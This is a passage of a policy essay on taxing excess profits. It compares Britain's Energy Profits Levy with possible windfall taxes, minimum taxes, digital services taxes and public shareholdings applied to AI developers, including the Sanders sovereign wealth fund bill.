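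On paper, Britain is more generous than Australia to an established company with plenty of taxable profit. Suppose the company spends £100m on a field that will bring in income worth £60m today, all of it after the levy has ended. Tax relief reduces the company's cost to £15.75m. The income is taxed at only 40%, so the company keeps £36m and gains about £20m, even though the project costs £40m more than its income is worth. But if the government extends the levy again and taxes the income at 78%, the company keeps £13.2m and loses about £2.6m.

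Companies that cannot get refunds for their losses have instead merged with profitable ones, which can then deduct those losses. The OBR expects recent mergers to reduce receipts from Britain's permanent oil taxes by £1.3bn over six years, and assumes that future mergers will cost another £0.8bn. A profits tax without refunds would give AI developers the same incentive. A start-up with large losses would be worth more to a profitable technology group than to its own shareholders, so the tax would encourage the biggest companies to buy their rivals.

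### Did the levy reduce investment?

The industry thinks the levy deters investment. OEUK's *Six months on* (2026), a statement from the offshore energy companies' trade body, estimates that replacing the levy in early 2027 would unlock £50bn of investment. OEUK's members would pay less tax if the government agreed, and the estimate is based on their intentions, which aren't evidence of what they would do. The UK government's *Energy Profits Levy* (2024) acknowledges only that investment in oil and gas projects "may be impacted" by the higher rate.

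The levy's effect is hard to isolate because other policies changed at the same time. The government banned new drilling licences, and a long court battle held up two large fields, Jackdaw and Rosebank. *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* (Lyon, 2026) reports that ministers approved Jackdaw in October 2026 but had yet to decide on Rosebank. Such delays would have reduced investment under any tax.

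The North Sea is also running out of oil and gas. Production has been falling since the early 2000s, two decades before the levy. This makes it hard to believe the Conservative MP Harriet Cross, who told the House of Commons that the expected fall in production was all due to taxes and regulation and had nothing to do with the size of the basin (Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025)). The OBR's latest forecast has production falling by about 10% a year from 2027 to 2031, or 41% over the five years. If no new fields open, it falls by 14% a year, or 53% in total. So even if taxes and regulation blocked every new field, more than three-quarters of the decline would have happened anyway. The forecast doesn't account for the possibility that lower taxes would persuade companies to drill more wells in their existing fields.

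Frequent changes to the levy's rate may do more damage than the rate itself. According to the OBR's *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), the combined rate on newer fields rose from 50% to 62% in 2011, fell in three steps to 40% in 2016, and then rose in three steps to 78%. The study of American state taxes by Ljungqvist and his colleagues suggests that such changes don't cancel out, since firms took less risk after tax increases but no more after cuts. However, the study covered American firms of all kinds, so it is an imperfect guide to oil companies, and North Sea investors have also faced large swings in prices.

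The UK government has accepted part of this criticism. The foreword to its *Oil and Gas Price Mechanism Consultation* acknowledges "several changes to the fiscal regime" and promises long-term certainty. That promise will be hard to keep if energy prices rise again and voters want more than the new levy collects.

### A larger deduction for cutting emissions

Since January 2023 the levy has favoured spending on equipment that cuts emissions from oil and gas production. The government reduced the extra deduction for ordinary investment from 80% to 29% but kept it at 80% for this equipment. A profitable company that spent £100 on such equipment saved £109.25 in tax, £9.25 more than it spent.

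HMRC's *OT21750*, a page of the tax authority's manual, sets out which spending qualifies. The spending must be on capital, which excludes running costs and leases. Cutting greenhouse gases must be one of its main purposes, which companies can prove with project plans and minutes of meetings. The spending must also fall into one of several categories, such as low-carbon power, connections to the grid, or equipment to capture gas that would otherwise escape.

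In the manual's examples, converting a diesel generator to run on 20% biofuel doesn't qualify, but converting it to run on 80% biofuel does. If a company spends £1m on a generator and £700,000 of that goes on changing its fuel, only the £700,000 counts. A floating wind turbine for a new oil field qualifies because the field would have produced more emissions without it. The state can therefore pay more than the full cost of equipment for a field that adds to total emissions.

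The total cost of the deduction is unclear. The UK government's *Energy Profits Levy* (2023), which introduced it, gives a costing only for the levy as a whole. Each £100 of spending that qualified for the higher rate in 2023 cost the Treasury £17.85 more than £100 of ordinary investment would have. The New Economics Foundation's *The windfall tax was supposed to rein in fossil fuel profits* (2023) put the tax relief for oil and gas companies at up to £18.1bn, but that figure includes relief for ordinary investment. The figure also overstates the subsidy, because any tax that lets companies deduct their costs gives relief on investment.

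There is even less evidence on results. The 2023 paper predicts that companies will invest more in cutting emissions, and links the deduction to an industry target of reducing them by 25% in 2027 and 50% by 2030. Meeting that target would be weak evidence that the deduction worked, since production is falling by about a tenth every year and emissions should fall with it. To judge the deduction, researchers would need to know which equipment the companies would have bought without it.

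A deduction for safety spending in an AI windfall tax could copy several of these rules. The list of categories is probably more useful than the purpose test, because almost any work that makes a model more reliable has safety as one of its purposes. Leak detectors qualify only if the company intends to fix the leaks they find, and a similar rule could exclude safety tests whose results nobody acts on. But copying the restriction to capital spending would exclude salaries and rented computing power, which probably make up most of the cost of AI safety work.

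The rate would also need to be set more carefully than Britain's was. When tax relief is worth more than 100% of the spending, a profitable company gains from any spending that meets the definition, even if it is useless. At current British rates, a developer that relabelled $1bn of ordinary research as safety work would save another $251m in tax. A developer without profits would get nothing until it made some. Tax Journal's *Autumn Statement 2022 windfall taxes* (2022) notes the same problem for oil companies. Britain's deduction is also part of a temporary levy, so it will end when the levy does, even if the emissions continue.

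### Taxing money already spent

Britain's levy raised £6.5bn in its second and third financial years, partly from fields that companies had built long before. The government argued that companies had chosen to build those fields without counting on a war to raise prices. But oil companies invest for decades and count on a few years of high prices to make up for the bad ones, so some of the 2022 profit was quasi-rent. In 2015–16 and 2016–17, for example, the state repaid more in North Sea taxes than it collected.

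Suppose a government does the same to AI. After the break-even project has succeeded, it announces a 38% levy on the $55bn of receipts and allows no deduction for earlier spending. It collects $20.9bn, and the model stays on sale. But if the next investors see a one-in-four chance of another such levy, their expected receipts fall from $11bn to just under $10bn, and they don't fund the project.

The same fear lowers the expected return on safety spending. With a one-in-four chance of the levy, testing that a developer pays for beforehand returns $1.36 per dollar instead of $1.50. If the developer is sure the levy is coming, the return falls to $0.93, so the developer cancels the testing.

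Uncertainty about when a levy will end can matter even more. A hypothetical AI developer under British rules pays for testing in 2026 to protect profits in 2028. In March it would have expected to deduct the cost at 78% and pay 40% on the profits, so testing worth $1.50 per dollar before tax would have returned $4.09. By October, because the price of oil and gas had changed, it would have expected to pay 78% in both years, and the return would have fallen to $1.50 even though the testing and the danger were the same.

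Australia tried to avoid punishing past investors by letting them deduct the value of their mines. In the running example, this would be fair to the break-even project, which is worth about $55bn on the day it succeeds, so it would deduct $55bn and pay nothing. But the good project, worth about $100bn on that day, would also pay nothing, even though its receipts exceed what investors needed by $45bn. Letting each developer deduct only the $10bn it spent would tax the good project, but it would also tax the winner of the break-even project on its $45bn of quasi-rent.

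If a government let Anthropic deduct its value at listing, about $1.5tn, over 25 years, as Australia let mining companies do with their mines, the company could earn $60bn a year before owing any tax. Its revenue, at the latest quarterly pace, is $68bn a year.

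## Excess-profit taxes on companies that operate across borders

Britain can tax North Sea profits because companies have to pump the oil out of British waters, but an AI developer can earn money in Britain without reporting much profit there. A British customer of OpenAI, for example, contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary or its American parent, as Wossnig notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026). A British excess-profit tax would collect little from that sale, however much rent it produced.

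### Profit that leaves as a licence fee

Suppose a developer sets up a British subsidiary, which sells access to its model for £1,000m a year and spends £300m on staff and computing. At a company tax rate of 25%, the subsidiary would owe £175m on its £700m profit. But an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax owns the model, and charges the subsidiary £650m a year for the right to sell access to it. The subsidiary deducts the fee, reports a profit of £50m and pays Britain £12.5m. The affiliate pays £32.5m in its own country, so the group's total tax falls from £175m to £45m.

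Most countries require affiliates to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but a frontier model has no market price for a tax office to compare with the £650m.

Profit shifting of all kinds costs governments between $100bn and $240bn a year, according to figures in the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, says Google pays over 80% of its company tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue. Some of that gap is reasonable, because Google does much of its research there. A licence fee can be fair payment for research, and disputes are usually about its size.

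### A simulation of an automated Britain

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated what these fees might do to a heavily automated Britain. The model includes 2,000 households, along with companies, the government and the rest of the world, and runs for 600 periods. Robots eventually take over about 95% of routine tasks, and AI takes over about 99% of cognitive tasks, on a schedule Wossnig sets in advance.

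A foreign company owns the AI and charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value added by the cognitive part of the economy. The markup comes to about 13% of national output and leaves Britain every period as a tax-deductible licence fee.

| Tax | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of British capital at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company tax only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
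| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

A withholding tax applies to the fee itself as it leaves the country, so the subsidiary can't avoid it by reporting no profit. Tax treaties commonly cap such taxes at rates between a few per cent and the mid-teens, so Britain could not simply charge 30%.

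Company tax raises nothing in the simulation because the rent goes abroad as a deductible fee and competition removes the remaining profit on machines. Wossnig assumes that the rent goes abroad, so the result mainly shows what would follow if AI companies managed to book all their rent there, and is not evidence that they will.

The AI levy does better, but it isn't a tax on rent. To raise 3.7% of output, a 10% levy must apply to about 37% of output, nearly three times the rent. Most of the revenue therefore comes from income that would be needed to pay for computing and other costs. When Wossnig lets the owner supply less AI in response to the levy and a withholding tax, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level. The size of the fall is illustrative, because the model caps the loss in each period to keep it from growing implausibly large.

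Moving the servers abroad makes almost no difference to the levy or the withholding tax, because both depend on sales and payments in Britain. Changing where the owner books the fee matters more. Under the full set of taxes, revenue falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output as the owner gets better at routing the fee through a low-tax country.

The figures for foreign ownership need more caution. The baseline assumes that the foreign owner spends all its British income on British assets. If it spends all the money on imports from Britain instead, its share of British capital falls from about 70% to zero. The size of the rent is also an assumption, and today's frontier developers mostly lose money. If free models became as good as the best ones that companies charge for, there would be no rent for Britain to tax. If the owner gained enough pricing power, though, the rent could reach a quarter of output.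 The simulation also leaves out tax treaties, the global minimum tax and retaliation by other countries, all of which affect whether Britain could use these taxes.

Wossnig runs a second version in which the AI's owners live in the country that uses it, as in the United States. The rent then stays in that country, which can tax it through ordinary wealth and dividend taxes.

### Taxing returns above a set rate

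The most direct tax on excess profit exempts a fixed return on the money a company has invested and taxes the rest of its profit. If P is profit, K is invested capital, r is the allowed return and t is the tax rate, the company owes t × (P − rK). Australia's two mining taxes worked roughly like this. No group of countries has agreed to apply such a tax to multinational companies.

Suppose the allowed return is 10%, the tax rate is 50%, and a company that fails gets no refund. If the break-even project in the running example succeeds, its profit is $45bn and its allowance is $1bn, so it owes $22bn. The allowance is so small that the tax works almost like a plain 50% profits tax without refunds. Investors refuse the break-even project, and the good project barely goes ahead.

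The threshold fails because it applies to each company separately, after the result is known. Suppose exactly one of five break-even projects succeeds. If a single company owns all five, it spends $50bn and takes in $55bn. Its $5bn profit is exactly 10% of what it invested, so it owes no tax. If five separate companies own them, the winner owes $22bn and the four losers owe nothing, although total spending and revenue are the same.

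Loss refunds would remove the difference. Each losing company falls $11bn short of its allowed profit, because it lost $10bn instead of earning a $1bn return. Refunding half of that shortfall would give each company $5.5bn, so the four refunds would use up the entire $22bn.

### Dividing profits by where customers are

A tax on excess returns still needs a rule for which country may collect it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, coordinated a two-part plan, known as Pillar One and Pillar Two.

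Pillar One would apply to the largest multinationals and treat profit above 10% of revenue as residual profit. Countries where the customers live would gain the right to tax a quarter of it. Suppose a group makes a profit of $30bn on revenue of $100bn. Its residual profit is $20bn, so those countries would share the right to tax $5bn. If a tenth of the revenue came from customers in France, France could tax $500m, which would raise $125m at a 25% rate.

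In NVIDIA's latest quarter, about $65.9bn of its $77.5bn operating income would have counted as residual profit, and countries would have divided $16.5bn of taxable profit. OpenAI and Anthropic made losses, so countries would have had no profit to divide from either company.

A margin on sales is a worse measure of rent than a return on investment. Suppose a cloud company needs $5 of buildings and chips for every dollar of yearly sales, and its investors require a 10% return. It has to make 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales to meet that requirement. None of this profit is rent, but Pillar One would count 40 cents of it as residual profit.

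Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of objections from the United States, which withdrew its support for the wider deal in January 2025. The Windfall Trust says that giving customers' countries a larger share of the taxable profit would not change the total tax collected, but that is true only if those countries charge the same rate as the countries losing the profit.

### The 15% minimum and its American exemption

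Pillar Two, which is partly in force, aims to make every multinational with yearly revenue of €750m or more pay at least 15% on its profits wherever it books them. In the licence example, the affiliate pays 5% on £650m, so it would owe another 10%, or £65m, before some allowances. The group's total tax would rise from £45m to £110m, still £65m less than if it had kept the profit in Britain.

Britain might not receive any of the extra money. The affiliate's own country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If that country doesn't, the parent company's country can charge the parent. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect the difference.

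On 5 January 2026, the 147 countries and territories working on the rules agreed to exempt American groups from the last two of these steps. They said American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits firmly enough, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The exemption applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, but American groups still owe any domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). The accounting network RSM reports that only the United States met the conditions when countries approved the deal.

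Whether the minimum applies to an American developer therefore depends on where it books its licence fees. If the affiliate's country has a top-up tax, the £65m is still due. Otherwise, no other country can collect it under these rules, although America's own minimum taxes may apply. Milin and Georges criticise this result in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, but prefer it to abandoning the minimum.

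Even a complete 15% minimum tax would fall on the normal return as well as on rent, and a developer with a 100% return would pay the same rate as one with a 10% return.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax applies to revenue from customers in a country, which avoids arguments about profit. Britain has charged 2% since 2020. France, Italy, Spain and Austria have similar taxes, and Rzeczpospolita's *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026) reports plans for such taxes in Poland and Belgium.

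On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide 3% tax on income from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with more than €750m in worldwide revenue and over €50m in digital revenue in the EU, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*. The list of taxed income does not include fees for using AI models, so OpenAI might owe tax on advertisements in ChatGPT but not on subscriptions.

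The EU's planned digital tax revives a 2018 proposal that member states never agreed on. A summit in late November ended without a deal on new EU revenues, according to B.T.'s *Costa tror fortsat på budgetaftale efter dybt splittet EU-topmøde* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, nevertheless claimed "broad support" for it (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026).

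American opposition may decide the matter. In June President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax on American companies (CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). Kitson (2026) reports in *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* that the State Department repeated its objection as the summit began. Rzeczpospolita lists Canada and Turkey among the countries that have already given in to American pressure.

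If the EU did add AI fees, the tax could stop the break-even project, just as the 3% revenue tax in the American token bill could.

### The Windfall Trust's progressive tax

The Windfall Trust proposes building on both pillars over many years. Countries where a company has customers would gain the right to tax 30%, 40% or even 50% of its residual profit, instead of the planned 25%. The minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%, above the ordinary company tax in many countries. Smaller companies would still pay the rate their own governments set. In the trust's example, OpenAI might one day pay over 30% on a profit of $100bn, while a family business paid 20%.

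Total profit is a poor guide to rent, although the trust presents this tax as a way to capture it. A company that earns $100bn on $1tn of investment would pay the top rate, even though its 10% return is exactly what investors in the running example require. A company that earns $1bn on $1bn of investment would pay the basic rate despite its 100% return. The trust acknowledges that the tax would also give large companies a reason to split into smaller ones.

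It also accepts that the plan has little chance now, and presents it as something to have ready if AI causes a recession or politics changes.

### How much the taxes might raise

The available estimates cover multinationals in every industry, and AI companies would provide only part of the money.

| Tax | Estimated yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| EU digital services tax at 3% | €5.9bn |
| Global minimum tax at 15% | $155bn–190bn |
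| Global minimum tax at 25% | At least $400bn |
| Global minimum tax at 15%, EU countries only | About €80bn |
| Global minimum tax at 21%, EU countries only | Nearly €170bn |

The OECD made the worldwide estimate for a 15% minimum, and the EU Tax Observatory made the two estimates for EU countries. The Windfall Trust made its own rough guess of $400bn, assuming that a higher rate would reach the many countries that now charge between 15% and 25%. Exempting American groups from part of the rules must reduce the amount, because many of the most profitable companies are American.

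The American government expects to collect $404bn from company tax and $1.8tn from payroll taxes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Even if the United States received the entire $400bn, that would replace less than a quarter of its payroll-tax revenue.

A digital tax on AI fees would raise much less at first. Based on their latest quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $108bn a year. If a fifth of it came from the EU, a 3% tax there would raise about $650m a year.

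### Would research move, or only profits?

A tax on the worldwide profits of British companies gives a developer a reason to move its headquarters out of Britain, and a tax on income from models trained in Britain gives it a reason to train them elsewhere. A tax on sales to British customers gives it no reason to move its researchers abroad.

Reported profits are the easiest to move. Wossnig uses an estimate by Heckemeyer and Overesch (2017) that reported profit falls by about 0.8% for each percentage point of extra tax. If a country where companies report €10bn raised its rate from 15% to 25%, they would report about €9.2bn, and revenue would still rise from €1.5bn to €2.3bn. AI profits probably move more easily than average, because much of an AI company's value lies in a model that an affiliate can own on paper. The estimate is also based on ordinary tax differences, so it is a poor guide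 to the effect of a rate like Norway's 78%.

Research on patents supports the same conclusion. A company can change a patent's legal owner without moving any scientists, and Rachel Griffith, Helen Miller and Martin O'Connell (2014), in *Ownership of Intellectual Property and Corporate Taxation*, found that taxes influence the country in which companies hold their patents.

Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, followed the American scientists with the most patents and found that both personal and company taxes had large effects on which states they moved to. The effect between countries is probably smaller, because moving abroad is much harder than moving between American states and may require a visa and a new language. But so few people know how to train a frontier model that even a few moves could matter.

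The minimum tax reduces the gain from moving to a lower-tax country. If every country charged at least 15%, a developer that now pays 21% could save no more than six cents per dollar of profit by moving. The American exemption also gives developers a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States, because it covers only groups with an American parent. Countries can still compete for laboratories with tax incentives. The January deal protects some incentives linked to real activity, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

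### Moving to weaker safety rules

Wossnig warns that taxing a country's own AI companies could push their work to places with lighter rules. The concern is reasonable, but the simulation doesn't test it, and the studies of patents and scientists don't measure safety rules.

If a developer moves only its profits, its researchers remain under the same safety laws as before. Safety may still suffer, because a subsidiary that pays out nearly all its revenue in licence fees has little left to pay damages after an accident. A government could require the subsidiary to carry insurance or make the parent company liable.

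If the research itself moves, the effect on oversight depends largely on how the safety rules work. A country can require testing of every model sold to its residents, wherever the developer trained it. That rule would not cover a model that the developer uses only inside its own laboratory, for instance to help build the next one. A tax that drove training abroad could therefore weaken oversight at the stage when outsiders know least about the model.

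### Tax rates and safety budgets

Profit shifting can make safety spending more attractive. Suppose a profitable developer deducts its testing in the United States at 21% and books the profit that the testing protects in a country with a 5% tax. The multiplier (1 − f)/(1 − n) is 0.95/0.79, or 1.20, so testing that returned $1.50 per dollar before tax returns $1.80 after tax. A 15% minimum tax on the foreign profit reduces that to $1.61. Capabilities spending gets the same advantage. The advantage shrinks if the tax office makes the foreign affiliate pay its share of the research, since part of the deduction then moves abroad with the profit.

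A progressive tax has the opposite effect on a growing company. If a developer deducts the cost of testing at a 20% tax rate and later pays 30% because its profits have grown, the testing returns $1.31. If the developer is making losses and can never use the deduction, the return falls to $1.05.

The 50% tax on returns above 10% affects a developer more if it has only one project. Its testing then returns about $0.83, the same as under a 50% windfall tax that lets it carry losses forward.

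## Public shares in AI companies

One attraction of having the public own shares in AI companies is that whoever owns shares in a developer's parent company owns part of its profit, even if the developer moves its reported profit to a low-tax country. On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious plan so far, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It would give a public fund half of every large AI company and pay the existing owners nothing.

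### What the Sanders bill would do

The U.S. Senate text applies to companies that run AI data centres, supply chips and other equipment for AI, build advanced robots, or develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company qualifies once it receives more than $200m a year from these activities. Most developers make no profit yet, and Reason (2026) points out that a test based on receipts covers more of them than a test based on profit would.

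The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Companies with other businesses would get 90 days to split them off, and the Treasury would take shares only in the AI business.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also gives the Treasury one share for every new share a covered company issues later, including shares for its staff. At its latest rate of share-based pay, OpenAI would owe the Treasury roughly $2.6bn of shares every quarter on top of the first transfer.

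A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would pick the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Each year 5% of the fund's market value would be available for payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders expects this to pay for more than $1,000 a person (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

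According to Roll Call (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Finance Committee on the day it was introduced.

### Paying the dividend

Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reads this as a ban on selling them and asks where the money would come from. The obvious source is dividends, but a company pays the same dividend on every share of the same class, so to provide $350bn a year for the fund, the companies would have to pay out $700bn in total. That is more than twice NVIDIA's yearly operating income at its latest pace. Anthropic, at its $1.5tn listing value, would have to pay out $75bn a year, more than its revenue.

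The fund could borrow against its shares instead, but it would then owe interest and could lose heavily if share prices fell. For some years, the public would probably have a large paper gain, but each person would receive much less than $1,000.

Axios also asks whether the plan would take from the people it is meant to help, because pension funds own many of the shares. On paper, most Americans would still gain. Divided equally, a $7tn fund would be worth about $20,000 a person, so only people who owned more than about $40,000 of the companies' shares would lose more than they received.

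### Smaller stakes and stakes the state pays for

The idea of collecting the tax in shares comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They would also have AI companies issue new shares to a public fund, but not enough to give it control. They want the rate to be high enough to give the public a real say and to compensate workers and writers, without driving away too much private investment. They leave the exact rate to politicians. They insist on a single payment because even a low yearly rate would eventually give the state control. If a company handed over 5% of its shares every year, the state would own more than half after 14 years.

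Professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz still welcomed the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they say that it puts their idea into practice, and contrast it with the voluntary deals that President Trump and Sam Altman prefer. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American public funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The professors fear that a private bargain would leave the public without votes, and that the companies would get lighter regulation in return.

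A 5% gift is small, but investors who expected it would allow for it. It would cost them as much as a 5% tax on receipts, which leaves the project in the running example $0.5bn short of breaking even.

A fund that buys its shares on the open market, as Norway's oil fund does, doesn't discourage investment. It also captures no rent, because the share price already includes it. The fund gains only if AI companies do better than investors expected. It might still be useful as insurance, since AI shares would probably do well if AI replaced much of people's paid work. But Axios notes that such funds usually belong to countries with a surplus to invest, and the United States would have to borrow the money or raise taxes.

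### When investors see the transfer coming

Suppose the break-even project has just succeeded and the company is worth $55bn. If the state takes half the company without warning, it gets $27.5bn and the model stays on sale. If investors also believe the state will never do this again, they fund the next project on the same terms as before. Under these two conditions, the state can take any amount without losing investment, even when everything it takes is quasi-rent, as it is here.

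Now suppose investors know beforehand that the state will take half of any developer that succeeds. Their expected receipts from the break-even project fall from $11bn to $5.5bn, which is worth $5bn today, $5bn less than the $10bn they put in. Even the good project falls $0.9bn short, because the transfer, unlike a 50% profits tax, allows no deduction for costs.

The bill resembles the second case more than the first. A start-up that fails never reaches $200m of receipts and gets nothing from the state, while one that succeeds gives up half its shares. Sanders's office presents the lack of loss-sharing as an advantage, promising that if values fall "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". It is also the main way the bill harms projects that still need funding.

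The effect is much milder at a company the state already half owns. If that company pays for a project out of its own cash, half of that cash would otherwise have belonged to the state, so the state shares the cost as well as the receipts, as Norway does through its direct ownership share in an oil field.

| How the project gets its money, and what the state holds | Break-even project, value to private investors today, $bn | Good project |
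|---|---|---|
| Private investors pay, no public shares | 0 | 8.2 |
| Private investors pay, state receives half the shares free | −5.0 | −0.9 |
| Company pays from its own cash, state already owns half | 0 | 4.1 |
| State pays half the cost and receives half the shares | 0 | 4.1 |

A covered company that needs new money from investors is in the second row, because it has to match every share it sells with a free one for the Treasury. Anthropic raised $119.5bn around its listing and would have had to give the Treasury matching shares throughout. The bill therefore favours NVIDIA, which can fund research from its profits, over developers that are still losing money. It also gives those developers a reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and borrowing would make them more likely to go bankrupt if revenue fell short.

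Safety spending follows the same pattern. If a start-up expects to lose half its shares, testing that would have returned $1.50 per dollar returns $0.75, as it would under a 50% windfall tax with no loss refund. If a company is already half publicly owned and pays for the testing from its own cash, private shareholders still get $1.50 per dollar of their share of the cost.

### Promising never to do it again

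If a government took half of the AI industry and met little resistance, it would have a strong incentive to do so again when the next group of companies grew rich. It would gain by promising restraint before investors put in their money and breaking the promise afterwards. Investors understand this, so the promise may do little to reassure them.

If investors see a one-in-four chance that the state will take half of a successful company, the project that would otherwise break even falls about $1.3bn short. They would still fund the good project unless they thought the chance was above 90%. Fear of another transfer would therefore stop marginal projects long before it stopped very profitable ones.

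The history of one-time wealth taxes gives governments some reason for caution. Barry Eichengreen (1990), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, reviewed these taxes and found that most of them failed because parliaments argued about them for so long that owners had time to move their money. The main exception was in Japan after the Second World War, under American occupation. Sanders announced his plan in a newspaper more than two weeks before he introduced the bill, and it would take effect 90 days after becoming law, so owners would have advance warning.

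The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, argues that Trump's deals made Sanders's plan easier to propose, because each party can point to what the other has done. This claim is hard to test, but investors who believe it will worry about every future government, including those that promise to leave them alone.

For investors to believe that a levy would be the last, it would have to exempt companies founded later. Neither the bill nor the professors' proposal exempts them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI and that public directors might delay some kinds of development, but they consider both drawbacks smaller than the harm AI already does.

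### Valuation and the $200m line

Payment in shares avoids one difficulty of a wealth tax, because the Treasury doesn't need to know what a company is worth to take half of it. The yearly payout does depend on a valuation. For listed companies, the bill uses market prices averaged over month-ends, which would smooth out swings like the one on Anthropic's first day of trading. For unlisted companies, the Treasury would use the latest share sale or an appraisal.

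Splitting companies in two would be much harder. Axios compares the line between AI and other business to the line between online and offline business in 1998, which soon disappeared. If Amazon had to separate its AI data centres from the rest of its cloud division, its managers would have a strong incentive to keep the most valuable customers and patents in the non-AI part.

Suppose a start-up is worth $4bn and its receipts are about to pass the $200m threshold. Crossing it would cost the owners $2bn, so they might hold back sales or sell the company to a larger developer for cash while they still own all of it. Like Britain's levy without refunds, the bill could encourage big companies to buy small ones.

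### Is it a tax or a taking?

The American constitution forbids the government from taking private property without "just compensation". *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that seizing half a company's stock is plainly a taking, whatever Congress calls it. The post was written before the bill's text appeared. The Supreme Court has ruled that New York took property when it made a building's owner give up a small piece of roof for a cable box. The post adds that controlling how property is used is a central part of owning it, and that Sanders openly wants control.

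Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that every tax takes private property without paying for it, and that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating any. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But they concede that the courts let a tax claim interchangeable goods but not specific property, and that nobody has tested which category shares fall into.

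Taking oyster shells gave Maryland no say in how anyone ran an oyster business, so it is a weaker precedent than it seems. Non-voting shares, or a choice to pay the same value in cash, would be easier to defend as a tax. If the courts called the transfer a taking, the government would owe the owners the market value of the shares and so would capture no rent.

### Foreign owners and foreign developers

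Issuing new shares dilutes every existing shareholder, including foreign investors whose gains are hard to tax through an American profits tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz give the example of a Saudi state fund with a large holding in an American AI company. The United States can't easily tax that fund, but new shares would dilute its stake as much as anyone else's.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American after a foreign takeover if its old shareholders owned more than half of it. The same would apply if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the new country.

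This might keep existing companies from moving abroad. It would not stop researchers from leaving to found a developer in London or Singapore, and they would have more reason to do so than under any tax examined so far. The bill's definition is not limited to American companies, but it is hard to see how the Treasury could make a foreign company issue shares.

### Votes as a route to safety

Unlike a neutral tax, voting rights on public shares could lead a developer to pay for safety that mainly benefits other people. Directors chosen by the commission could approve the $100m programme described earlier, which protects only $50m of profit but spares outsiders $1bn of expected harm. The net cost would be $25m to the fund and $25m to the private shareholders.

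The bill allows such decisions. Under it, the commission must promote public safety, along with workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors it elects may pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders cannot sue them for it. The commission would elect as many directors as its shares allow, and half the shares would often be enough to win because some other shareholders never vote. Private investors would know this, so they would probably value their half at less than half of what the company was worth before.

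Owning half of every developer could also weaken the race between them. Suppose one developer can gain $2bn by skipping tests and releasing a model early, all at a rival's expense. An owner of half of each company gains $1bn, loses $1bn, and still bears its share of the extra danger, so it has good reason to tell both developers to wait.

However, the bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies' behavior. The rule protects customers from higher prices, but it would also seem to rule out a joint slowdown, which may be the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule, because all the public directors would be pursuing the same goals. If it can't be enforced, the slowdown might happen anyway, along with higher prices. An explicit exemption for safety decisions would be better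 than relying on weak enforcement.

### The owner as regulator

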